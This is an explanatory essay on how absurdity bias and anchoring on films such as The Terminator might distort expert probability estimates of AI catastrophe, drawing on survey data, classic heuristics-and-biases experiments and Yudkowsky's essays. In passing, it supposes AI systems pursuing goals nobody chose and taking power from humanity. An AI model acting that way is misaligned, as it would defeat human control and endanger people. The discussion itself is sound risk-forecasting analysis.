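# Detecting absurdity bias and fiction anchoring in expert assessments of AI risk

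## Expert estimates of AI risk and the problem of checking them

Expert estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, or end humanity's control over its own future, range from nearly zero to nearly certain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two main fears, that people might turn very powerful AI into a weapon and that people might lose control of it. The fear of losing control rests on several premises, including that companies will build systems more capable than people and that such systems may pursue goals nobody chose for them.

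Many participants in this dispute suspect that something other than evidence is influencing the other side's estimates. Absurdity bias is the error of judging a claim improbable because it is unlike what one is used to, when better evidence is available or familiarity is no guide. Fiction anchoring is the error of starting from a fictional scenario, such as a film about a robot uprising, and adjusting too little away from it. Either error could push an estimate up or down, although people who think the risk is small are usually accused of absurdity bias and people who think it is large are accused of fiction anchoring. For example, absurdity bias may lead someone to overrate the danger if they find it absurd that humans could keep control of a cleverer machine. Fiction anchoring may lead someone to underrate it if they picture dangerous AI as a metal soldier that the hero defeats.

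### Who gives the estimates, and how far apart they are

An expert assessment of AI risk is a judgment, by someone with relevant knowledge or skill, of how likely AI is to cause a particular harm. It usually takes the form of a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to state a credence, from a question on a conference stage to a long questionnaire with definitions. Expert assessments of risk are distinct from opinions about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, but someone with a credence of 2% could favour that and someone with a credence of 25% could oppose it.

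Most estimates of AI risk come from AI researchers, AI safety specialists and superforecasters. The researchers build the systems, and the AI Impacts survey, led by Katja Grace, has polled them repeatedly. Safety specialists work on the dangers full time. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. They debated the risk with specialists in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It is not obvious which group has the right expertise. Someone who knows how to train a neural network may not know how governments react to a new weapon, and no group has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

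Some of the most carefully defined recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute asked panel members about a catastrophe that AI directly causes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, that means an event that kills more than one person in ten within five years, counted against the world's population when the five years began. Panel members answered separately for different imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

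| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says the risk is roughly five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. The estimates change far more when the threshold for harm is lowered. When the institute asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the general public said 35%. The same panel can therefore look alarmed or relaxed depending on which estimate a newspaper reports.

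Safety specialists tend to give higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field that studies threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

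Much of the gap between estimates of 2% or 10% and 25% may exist because the two groups answered different questions, not because of bias. The summit's attendees would count AI systems taking power even if everyone survived, but the LEAP panel would not. Only the LEAP panel would count an AI-designed disease that killed a billion people before the world recovered. The summit's organisers also did not specify AI as the cause or ask people to assume slow or rapid progress. Their respondents interpreted the wording differently, too. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but added that it might not be bad. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment as long as considered human preferences kept a major influence on the future.

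A poll of leaders in the field of existential risk will also come out high because of selection, even if each of them reasons perfectly. People mostly join the field after concluding that the risk is worth devoting their careers to.

The experts are also uncertain about their own forecasts. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes roughly half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to uncertainty within each expert. That result covers all the questions in the panel's early rounds, most of which had nothing to do with catastrophe, so it is only a rough guide to forecasts of catastrophe. Still, it suggests that a single percentage from one expert leaves out much of that expert's uncertainty.

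### A probability for something that has never happened

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can check the figure, since it should rain on about one in ten such days. An AI catastrophe on this scale has never happened, so there is no frequency to check an estimate against. Decision theorists define the number through bets. Someone whose credence in an event is 10% would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) credits this approach with making probability rigorous for unique events. This approach also allows two people to hold different credences in the same event without either being incoherent. But the article adds that people don't derive their beliefs from bets; they bet on a team because they think it will win. Betting therefore defines an expert's credence in extinction but isn't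 much use for measuring it, especially since no one would be left to collect.

In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Some critics think such estimates are meaningless. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) objected that no data stand behind these figures and that they lend scientific authority to "an otherwise wild claim". She is right about the data, as far as that goes, because nobody has calculated these figures from the frequency of past cases. But calling the claim wild describes how it sounds, and whether that should count against it is the question in dispute.

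A probability estimate still matters for what a person ought to do, even if it isn't based on observed frequencies. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who says he is not an expert and doesn't know how worried to be, relays a calculation that many in the field find persuasive. By this calculation, reducing the chance of extinction by AI by a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives in expectation. The reliability of such calculations depends on the probabilities used in them.

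Waiting to see who was right will not help much. Suppose two people answer the same question about 2100, one with 2% and the other with 25%. Nobody can score their answers for more than seventy years, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be alive to do it. If 2100 arrives safely, the evidence will only slightly favour the first forecaster, who gave that outcome a probability of 98% while the second gave it 75%, a ratio of about 1.3. By comparison, a single toss that comes up heads favours the theory that a coin has two heads over the theory that it is fair by a ratio of 2. The LEAP forecasts are also conditional on how fast AI progresses, and since progress cannot be both slow and rapid, at least one row of the table above can never be checked against an outcome.

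In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Ezra Karger, an economist who works with the institute, argues for collecting the forecasts anyway. He points to the surveys of inflation and growth expectations that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison holds for tracking how opinion changes but not for finding out who is accurate, because inflation forecasters repeatedly learn, soon after they forecast, what inflation turned out to be.

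### Heuristics, biases and two classic experiments

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives a quick answer and is right often enough to be useful. A bias is the systematic error that results from relying on a heuristic when its cue is misleading. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of judging distance by how clear an object looks. Distant objects usually look blurrier, so the rule usually works, but people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on very clear days. Treating strange claims as improbable is also a heuristic, and a good one in ordinary life, so showing that an expert used it is not a criticism. A critic who alleges bias has to show that strangeness is a misleading guide to probability in the case at hand.

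Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting value when making an estimate. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Everyone had watched the wheel spin, so nobody had reason to think the number was informative, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust from the starting value but stop too soon. A film supplies no starting number, so the claim that fiction anchors estimates needs separate evidence.

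A framing effect occurs when people's answers change because of a difference in presentation that should not matter. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. In their version, 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same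 result as losing 400. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, which suggests that training does not reliably protect against it. The experiment measured choices between programmes, so whether wording shifts experts' credences about AI to the same degree is a separate empirical question.

They argue that imagination can mislead in both directions. People who vividly picture everything that could go wrong on an expedition will think it extremely dangerous, even if those accidents are unlikely, and they will underrate dangers they don't think of. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, applied the same idea to extinction, suggesting that people may underestimate the risk because humanity has never experienced it. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, offered this as a possibility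 and did not support it with an experiment on extinction forecasts.

### Looking for bias without an answer key

Asking people whether a film has influenced them does not work well. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which irrelevant information shifted people's judgments, and the people typically denied it. Since there is also no outcome to score estimates against, a tester has to look for signs of influence in the answers themselves.

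The wheel of fortune experiment shows that we can detect an error without knowing the right answer, in this case about the membership of the United Nations. The groups differed only in the number they had watched a wheel produce, so their median estimates of 25% and 45% cannot both accurately reflect what they knew. When estimates change in response to something that should not affect them, that is evidence of error.

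An estimate that doesn't change when it should is also evidence of bias. Tversky and Kahneman told some people that a set of personality sketches came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that the numbers were reversed. One sketch described a capable and well-liked man called Dick and gave no clue to his profession. People who heard the first mix should have put the chance that Dick was an engineer at 30%, and people who heard the second should have put it at 70%, but both groups said 50%.

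Similar checks apply to AI risk. The probability an expert gives for an AI catastrophe should not fall when the deadline moves from 2050 to 2100, and it should not exceed the probability they give for a catastrophe from any cause. The LEAP medians pass both checks. They rise with the deadline, and in the rapid scenario the median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 10% from AI and 15% from all causes. But passing proves little, because probabilities can be consistent with one another and still conflict with a person's other beliefs. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a gambler who thinks tails becomes more likely after every head. The gambler's probabilities for the whole game are perfectly consistent with one another, but they conflict with the gambler's own belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. There is no simple formal procedure for finding such conflicts.

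Failing a check is more informative than passing one, but it doesn't show the size or direction of the error. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments illustrates this, because they knew the correct answers. They took 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and asked one group to name a value so low, or so high, that the truth had only a 10% chance of lying beyond it. A second group saw the median values and judged the odds directly. If the two methods had agreed, the second group would have given odds of 9 to 1, but it gave 3 to 1. From these answers alone, a tester would know that the method of elicitation had changed the result, but not which group to trust. Comparison with the true figures showed that naming values had made people overconfident, since events they had put at 10% happened 24% of the time. Judging odds had made people too cautious, since events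 they had put at 34%, on average, happened 26% of the time. We have no true figures for AI catastrophe, so a tester who gets 2% from one wording and 10% from another may have found a real distortion and still not know which way to correct it.

The tester also has to show that the difference between the wordings is irrelevant. Swapping "extinction" for "disempowerment" should change an honest person's answer, because the two words describe different outcomes. And the tester has to check everyone's estimates, including those the tester agrees with. Yudkowsky warns that people who learn about biases and then look for them only in opponents become harder to correct than people who never heard of them.

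## Absurdity bias and when strangeness is evidence

Anyone who accuses an expert of absurdity bias needs to explain when a claim's strangeness, which is usually good evidence against it, stops being good evidence. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) offers an explanation.

Yudkowsky started from representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is to belong to a class, or to come from a process, by how closely it resembles the typical case. Tversky and Kahneman blamed this habit for people's mistaken estimates of the profession of a man named Dick. The absurdity heuristic seems to be the reverse, in that people judge an event less probable the less it resembles what a process normally produces. Yudkowsky's examples of such events are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, machines thinking and dead people coming back to life. LessWrong's wiki entry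 *Absurdity heuristic* describes the heuristic as very useful for detecting nonsense but says it has the same weaknesses as representativeness.

### Three circumstances in which the heuristic fails

Yudkowsky argues that the absurdity heuristic becomes a bias when someone knows the underlying laws but still judges by appearances. Nearly everything people let go of falls, so an object that falls upward seems absurd. But a person who understands why things fall can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, and how fast. The calculation should then completely replace the impression, which was only a substitute for it. Yudkowsky suspects that many people would still struggle to believe the calculation until they saw the balloon rise.

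His historical example is the American radio inventor Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused in 1913 of defrauding investors in the Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had said that it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic "before many years", and the prosecutors called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". His prediction came true on 21 October 1915, less than two years after the trial opened, when two engineers at the Eiffel Tower heard a man in Arlington, Virginia, say "hello" (TIME, 2015). The first two-way call across the Atlantic came more than eleven years later.

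The prosecutors had a better case than that quotation suggests. The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913) summarised their opening speech without mentioning the Atlantic. The prosecutors said news of the company's telephones aboard the US battleship fleet had driven the stock up to $30 a share, while the agency selling it passed on only $5 a share to the company. The Navy found the telephones useless at sea and dropped them. The defendants allegedly kept describing the business as flourishing, and paid dividends of 12% out of money raised by selling more stock. The indictment also concerned false statements about dividends and the radio telephone's commercial value, according to the Atlanta Constitution's *Lee De Forest Under Arrest* (1912). The jury convicted two of de Forest's partners and acquitted de Forest, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lee de Forest*.

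So the accusers were wrong about radio but, in the jury's view, right that there had been a fraud. This fits another of Yudkowsky's suggestions, that people are especially sensitive to absurdity when it might indicate cheating. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street is merely odd, but one who wants your wallet and promises that a little blue man will bring you gold in return is probably a thief. This sensitivity makes sense when money is at stake, and it is a reason to check the accounts of anyone who raises money on a strange promise, including an AI company. But it doesn't help anyone judge whether radio can carry a voice across an ocean.

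AI catastrophe has no equivalent of the balloon calculation. The LessWrong entry notes that people can sometimes work out a minimum for what future technology will be able to do, and so prove that something absurd-sounding is possible. Such an argument could refute the claim that machines can never outperform people, but it would not yield a probability that such machines kill anyone.

Yudkowsky's next circumstance is broader. It covers cases where no exact law is available, but people ignore abstract evidence that ought to outweigh appearances because the conclusion sounds silly. As an example, he cites studies finding that marginal spending on medicine brings no net benefit. People who reject this only because "medicine cures" are showing absurdity bias. He adds that people fail to take in abstract information for many reasons, and that it counts as absurdity bias only when the sense of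 absurdity stopped them. Someone who rejects the medical studies because of a flaw in their design may be mistaken, but isn't showing absurdity bias.

A commenter on the essay partly defended people who go by appearances, suggesting that they may distrust abstract reasoning because it seems more prone to error and overconfidence than a direct impression. Such distrust is often reasonable. The case for AI risk is a chain of abstract premises, and each one adds a chance of error. A sceptic who says which premise is weak, and roughly how weak, has weighed the argument. Absurdity bias is a better explanation when a sceptic can't fault any premise but still gives the conclusion no weight.

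The last circumstance matters most for AI. The heuristic extrapolates from how things usually look, so it fails when that changes over the period in question. Yudkowsky thinks this usually happens over fifty years. His list of absurdities includes a machine that holds a conversation, which hardly anyone now finds absurd, and an egg that unscrambles itself, which still seems absurd. He thinks some things can still be ruled out, and writes that nothing in the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Even so, the law held up far better than most people's sense of what was normal.

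Another commenter noticed a gap in this argument. Some surface regularities last for centuries and others for a decade, and it isn't obvious in advance which will last. People have controlled their machines for as long as they have had machines. Sceptics see that as a durable regularity and think a forecast that breaks it deserves suspicion. People who are worried about AI reply that it held only because no machine was more capable than its owners. The two sides disagree about how far the past can be extrapolated, and neither can settle that by finding the other's picture of the future ridiculous.

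### From "that sounds absurd" to "that is improbable"

Suppose an expert hears that AI might kill a billion people, finds the idea absurd and gives it a very low probability. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The claim is unlike anything the expert is used to.
2. Claims on this subject, over this length of time, usually turn out false when they strike the expert that way.
3. The expert has no better evidence about this particular claim.
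4. Therefore the claim is improbable.

Each premise can fail separately. The claim may feel unfamiliar because of its wording, or because the expert has never met the idea before. The link between unfamiliarity and falsehood depends on experience. A chemist's sense of what is absurd in chemistry comes from years of experiments that could have corrected it, but nobody has had such practice with machines more capable than people. There may also be better evidence than unfamiliarity, as there is with the balloon. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only that the claim is improbable, which could mean a probability of 10% or one in a million.

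Several other things look like this inference. One is a low prior that someone can justify, where a prior is the probability assigned before seeing the specific evidence. An expert might think that a catastrophe requires three separate failures, assign each a 20% chance if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply them to get 0.8%. Critics can dispute any of those figures or argue that there are other routes to disaster. The expert may be badly wrong, but hasn't relied on how strange the conclusion sounds.

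Demanding strong evidence is also legitimate, as long as the person demanding it updates when it arrives. Suppose someone gives a claim a prior probability of 0.1%, then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%. They would be right to still think the claim is probably false, but staying at 0.1% would mean ignoring the strong evidence they had asked for. It is therefore useful to ask a sceptic what observation would raise their estimate, and by how much.

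Status quo bias, a tendency to favour the present state of affairs, overlaps with absurdity bias but is a different error. A forecaster with status quo bias might underrate the chance of a recession, which is a change but sounds ordinary. One with absurdity bias might judge the recession correctly but dismiss quantum mechanics, which sounds absurd but describes how matter already behaves. Reluctance to look foolish differs from both because it affects what people say and may leave their beliefs unchanged. For example, an expert might privately put a risk at 10% but tell a journalist 1%.

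### Has crying "absurd" done worse than a coin?

Yudkowsky also makes the much stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done worse than maximum entropy, and people would have been better off saying "I don't know". Maximum entropy means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, so the answer to every yes-or-no question would be 50%.

The logarithmic score gives a way to test this. A forecaster's score on each claim is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse forecasts score further below it. Always saying 50% earns −0.69 every time. Someone who gives 1% to every claim they call absurd earns −0.01 when the claim turns out false and −4.61 when it turns out true. If a share q of those claims come true, the average is −4.61q − 0.01(1 − q), which falls below −0.69 once q passes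 about 15%. For any credence p below 50%, the threshold is ln(2(1 − p)) divided by ln((1 − p)/p):

| Credence given to every "absurd" claim | Share that must come true before always saying 50% does better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 7.5% |
| One in a million | 5% |

These thresholds are surprisingly high. A person who assigns a probability of one in a million to every strange claim still scores better than the coin unless more than one in twenty of them come true. So Yudkowsky's statement holds only if a substantial share of the things people called absurd happened.

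He doesn't say what share of absurd-sounding claims came true. The essay says that the heuristic ruled out "the actual outcomes", but a commenter pointed out that the absurd-sounding things which did happen are a highly selected sample. Testing the heuristic would require all the claims that people in 1900 found absurd, including the forgotten ones that came to nothing. The selection matters a great deal because, in a sample made up entirely of claims that came true, a careful forecaster who said 40% would score worse than someone who assigned 50% to every claim without thinking, as would anyone else who went below 50%. Nobody could follow the 50% rule consistently either, since ten incompatible stories about life in 2100 can't each have an even chance.

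The same commenter recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half were right or nearly right. This is one list recalled from memory, and whoever compiled it presumably left out whatever seemed ridiculous at the time. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert predictions, mostly about politics and economics, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance did happen, according to a review of the later book *Superforecasting*. If "little or no chance" had meant exactly 1%, those experts would have done about as well as the coin. But the phrase probably covered higher probabilities too, and an unexpected election result is different from a claim that people laugh at.

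Another reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that "absurd" is a very strong bet. Suppose it means 1%, and the person who says it is right nine times out of ten. Saying 1% instead of 10% makes the probability they gave the one true claim ten times lower, which far outweighs what they gain from the extra confidence on the other nine. The arithmetic supports this. Over the ten claims, the person who said 1% gave the actual results a joint probability of 0.9%, against 3.9% for someone who said 10%. But a coin, which gives each claim 50%, gave those results only 0.1%. So the example shows that calling claims "absurd" is overconfident, which is a weaker charge than being worse than ignorance.

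Later in that exchange, the commenter who had raised the selection problem distinguished two meanings of "absurd", which seems to resolve most of the dispute. The word can mean that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is tiny, say below 1% or 0.1%. Surface implausibility is some evidence against a claim, but the commenter agreed that it can never justify a tiny probability on its own for something in the distant future.

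Strangeness is stronger evidence against a claim when a person's sense of the absurd more reliably separates false claims from true ones. Suppose an expert gives a claim a 20% probability before considering its strangeness, and false claims of that kind seem absurd to the expert four times as often as true ones. If the claim seems absurd, its odds fall from 1:4 to 1:16, and its probability to about 6%. To get from 20% to 0.01%, false claims would have to seem absurd about 2,500 times as often as true ones. It is hard to see how anyone could know that their intuitions about a world several decades away were that reliable. Strangeness might lower an expert's estimate of AI catastrophe from 20% to 6%, or even to 2%, but an estimate of one in a million needs other support.

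The score also shows why the extreme figures are the dangerous ones. If 5% of absurd-sounding claims come true, a person who always says 5% gets an average penalty of 0.20, and one who always says 1% does hardly worse, at 0.24. The penalty rises to 0.46 for someone who always says 0.01%, and to 0.69 for someone who always says one in a million, which is about the same as the coin's.

### When to dismiss a claim without investigating it

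Nobody can investigate every claim, so people have to dismiss some without looking into them. The blogger Scott Alexander addressed this problem in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, after a reader criticised him for mocking Neom, a Saudi plan that includes a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. Alexander believes some things that many people find absurd, including AI risk, so he could not easily argue that sounding absurd was enough reason to reject Neom.

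His defence is that every argument rests on a judgment of absurdity somewhere. Suppose he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. The calculation would assume that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check that against their past projects, but then he would be assuming that they have no secret construction technology, and checking that would require yet another assumption. It is closed-minded to question no assumptions, but nobody could finish questioning all of them, so everyone trusts intuition at some point.

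In public argument, Alexander would stop at the first level where the audience agrees. Almost nobody thought Neom was a good idea, so he felt free to mock it. He thinks mockery is wrong when there are people on both sides. When he was young, he read a book of supposed experiments proving extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals, but found only people calling it absurd, which didn't help him. By this standard, calling a claim absurd contributes little to the debate on AI risk, where informed people disagree and the reader wants to know why.

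He also worries about echo chambers. Readers who already doubted Neom might count his post as extra evidence, although he had reacted to the same surface features they had. Similarly, if twenty surveyed experts all dismiss AI catastrophe because it sounds like nonsense, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one expert's opinion.

Private thinking is harder because nobody is there to object. Alexander agrees with Yudkowsky's three circumstances as far as they go, but says they cover only the rare cases in which someone else has already supplied clear facts that contradict the intuition. They don't help a person who is thinking alone decide whether to stop or keep looking. He suggests some other methods, which he calls parts of a mediocre answer. People can make predictions and keep score, and if the things they give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are stopping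 too early. They can look again when someone they trust asks them to. They can also occasionally check something they feel sure of, in the hope that if everyone does this, somebody will catch the mistakes. Keeping score is the most concrete of these methods, but it trains people on questions that resolve soon, and the skill may not carry over to predictions about 2100.

He also suggests asking why a claim came up at all. If someone wonders for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, there is nothing to investigate. Neom deserves some thought only because the Saudi government says it can build the project, so anyone who dismisses the plan has to explain why a government would spend $500 billion on something absurd. Alexander's explanation is that the ruler is a megalomaniac whom nobody dares to contradict. He admits that this comes close to a style of argument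 he hates, which explains away an opponent's belief without showing that it is false.

Applied to AI, the question rules out dismissing catastrophe as a possibility picked at random, because some of the people who build the systems raise it themselves. A sceptic can answer that the companies gain from making their products sound powerful, or that the field attracts worriers. Those are reasons to discount the testimony, but both could be true even if the danger were real, so they aren't enough to dismiss it.

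People who have learned to distrust the absurdity heuristic sometimes make the opposite error and treat strangeness or ridicule as a sign of truth. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied to this error with a line he attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan, that people laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Ridicule is evidence for a claim only if true claims attract it more often than false ones. A list of vindicated inventors can't show that, because it omits the people who were ridiculed and wrong. Similarly, a list of absurd things that happened can't show that the heuristic does worse than a coin toss, because it omits the absurd things that didn't happen. Someone who raises their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe because respectable people once sneered at the idea is treating ridicule as evidence in the same mistaken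 way.

Another commenter's use of the word "absurd" suggests a better reason to look closely at strange claims. The commenter reserves it for claims that contradict an organising principle of a whole system of thought. Such a claim may well be false, but it would matter a lot if true, and the urge to dismiss it will be strong, so any evidence for it deserves slow and explicit attention. This is a reason to spend time on the claim, but it doesn't change the probability that the claim is true. Being right about one strange thing also doesn't vindicate whatever comes attached to it. Someone who bought Radio Telephone stock because they believed voices would soon cross the Atlantic was right about that but could still have lost all their money.

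## How fiction can pull a judgment up or down

Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) describes how people draw conclusions about the real world from fictional events. When he introduced people to the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a comparison with the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. These people knew that the films were fiction, and nobody who had seen the Terminator films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. But they reasoned as if the war had happened somewhere, perhaps on another planet. They would hear "Suppose we build a very smart AI" and ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

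Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has the most advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Blumenthal did not exist. He could fairly have replied that Vinge chose to write the character that way, possibly for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected to happen. A well-informed novelist's expectations deserve some weight, as any informed opinion does, but the events of the plot provide no further evidence.

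### Why stories are not a sample

Past cases help a forecaster when they are roughly representative of what happens, but writers choose plots that audiences will enjoy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky quotes, asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and no other civilisation takes its place. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than human heroes fighting off robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He called the resulting distortion good-story bias.

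Even after correcting for the taste for heroes, a story would not be a forecast, because a novelist has to choose one course of events, while a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance about the rest. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability.

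A film about a robot uprising is evidence that one is coming only if people are more likely to make such films in worlds where one is coming. Writers told stories about rebellious machines decades before anyone could build a capable one, so the dangers of real AI systems can hardly have shaped those stories.

### How a story gets into an estimate

In his chapter on global risks, Yudkowsky defines generalisation from fictional evidence as a mix of anchoring and availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two other mechanisms can add to the effect, since detail makes a scenario seem more plausible and people sometimes remember things from fiction as facts.

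In the wheel of fortune experiment, people's estimates stayed too close to a number they knew was random. Anchors can work even when they are ridiculous. Yudkowsky cites a 1997 experiment in which Strack and Mussweiler asked people to consider a particular year and then estimate when Einstein first visited the United States. The years 1215 and 1992 affected the estimates as much as the plausible years 1905 and 1939 did. Knowing that a film is far-fetched may therefore do little to stop it from anchoring a judgment.

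A film would anchor people to a scenario instead of a number. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* and removes whatever seems silly may still imagine robot armies fighting a long war and ask who will win. They may never consider an AI system that could defeat humanity without a war, or how much the outcome might depend on the system's design.

Yudkowsky uses bits of information to explain why a bad starting point matters so much. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim. He treats the world of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, meaning one possibility among 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence its odds would be 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and five more bits would raise that to 89%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering this particular scenario, and someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The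 Matrix* is considering it without that evidence. The 100 bits are only illustrative, since nobody can count the possible futures.

The availability of examples can distort estimates even when every example is real. Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study in which people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Combs and Slovic later counted how often two newspapers reported deaths from different causes, and found that people's errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with the papers' selective reporting of real deaths. Nobody can remember a real AI catastrophe on the scale that experts are asked about, so films may be most of what comes to mind.

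Detail can make an event seem more probable through the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination, and asked 88 undergraduates to rank statements about her by probability. Of these students, 89% ranked her being a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement as more likely than her being a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

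Another experiment ruled out the explanation that the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does. The shorter one has a 0.8% chance of starting at any given roll, and the longer one a 0.5% chance. Yet 65% of these students bet on the longer one, presumably because it looked more like the output of a mostly green die.

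Professional forecasters made the same kind of error at a congress on forecasting. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. The invasion made the break in relations easier to understand, but adding it could only make the forecast less probable. A film script consists almost entirely of such additions. This experiment is the most relevant to AI risk because its subjects were professionals judging an event that had not happened.

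### Remembering fiction as fact

People also learn false facts from stories. In three experiments, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003, *Learning Facts From Fiction*) had people read short stories containing correct and incorrect information about the world, then gave them a general knowledge test. Participants used both kinds of information in their answers, and reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect. They knew they were using the stories, but reading them also made participants more likely to believe they had known the answers before the experiment. This happened even with errors that people rarely made without reading the stories. An expert who says "I've always known that" may therefore be wrong about where the belief came from.

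Warnings do little to stop readers from relying on errors they read in fiction. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio told students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on those errors just as much. Simpler stories, which left readers more attention for checking, did not help either. Having readers press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

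Expertise may not help as much as one would hope. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) found that errors affected people's later answers just as much when they had known the correct fact as when they had not, even on questions they had first answered correctly with the highest confidence. These were general knowledge questions, so an AI researcher's years of work might still offer better protection on questions about AI. But a researcher who watches *The Terminator* could pick up an incidental assumption, such as that a machine must become conscious before it can be dangerous, even though they won't mistake its nuclear war for a real one.

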